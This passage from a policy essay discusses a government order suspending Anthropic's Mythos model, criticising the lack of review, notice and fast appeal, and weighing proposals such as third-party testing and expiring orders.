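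But one official acting alone can make a mistake that nobody else has a chance to catch. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the department had published no criteria and gave no notice. It warns that any administration could now use the same tool against any AI company that became inconvenient. It was hard not to suspect this in Anthropic's case, because the company was already suing the government over its blacklisting by the Pentagon.

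Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, two days before the letter, Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Outside testers could have checked the central claim in June fairly quickly by giving Amazon's tasks to Fable 5 and to rival models. But the White House's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing.

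After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four things: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The comparison with existing tools matters most for a suspension, because removing one model achieves little if many others can do the same. But if this were the only test, every developer could argue that rival models can do the same, and no model would ever be suspended. If several models share a serious flaw, it makes sense for the order to cover all of them.

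An appeal is useful only if it is decided quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a petition would not suspend the order and would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A better rule would let officials act at once but make the order expire after perhaps a week unless a judge with access to the secret evidence extended it. A week would have been long enough for Anthropic to run its comparison and for the government to answer it.

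These orders can harm a model's users as much as its owner. In early June Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the order cut off that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some of those users were trying to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. H.R. 9917 would require companies to warn users of a shutdown, and would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But it gives only the company a right to petition or seek review, so a customer like Legion would depend on the company to challenge the order.
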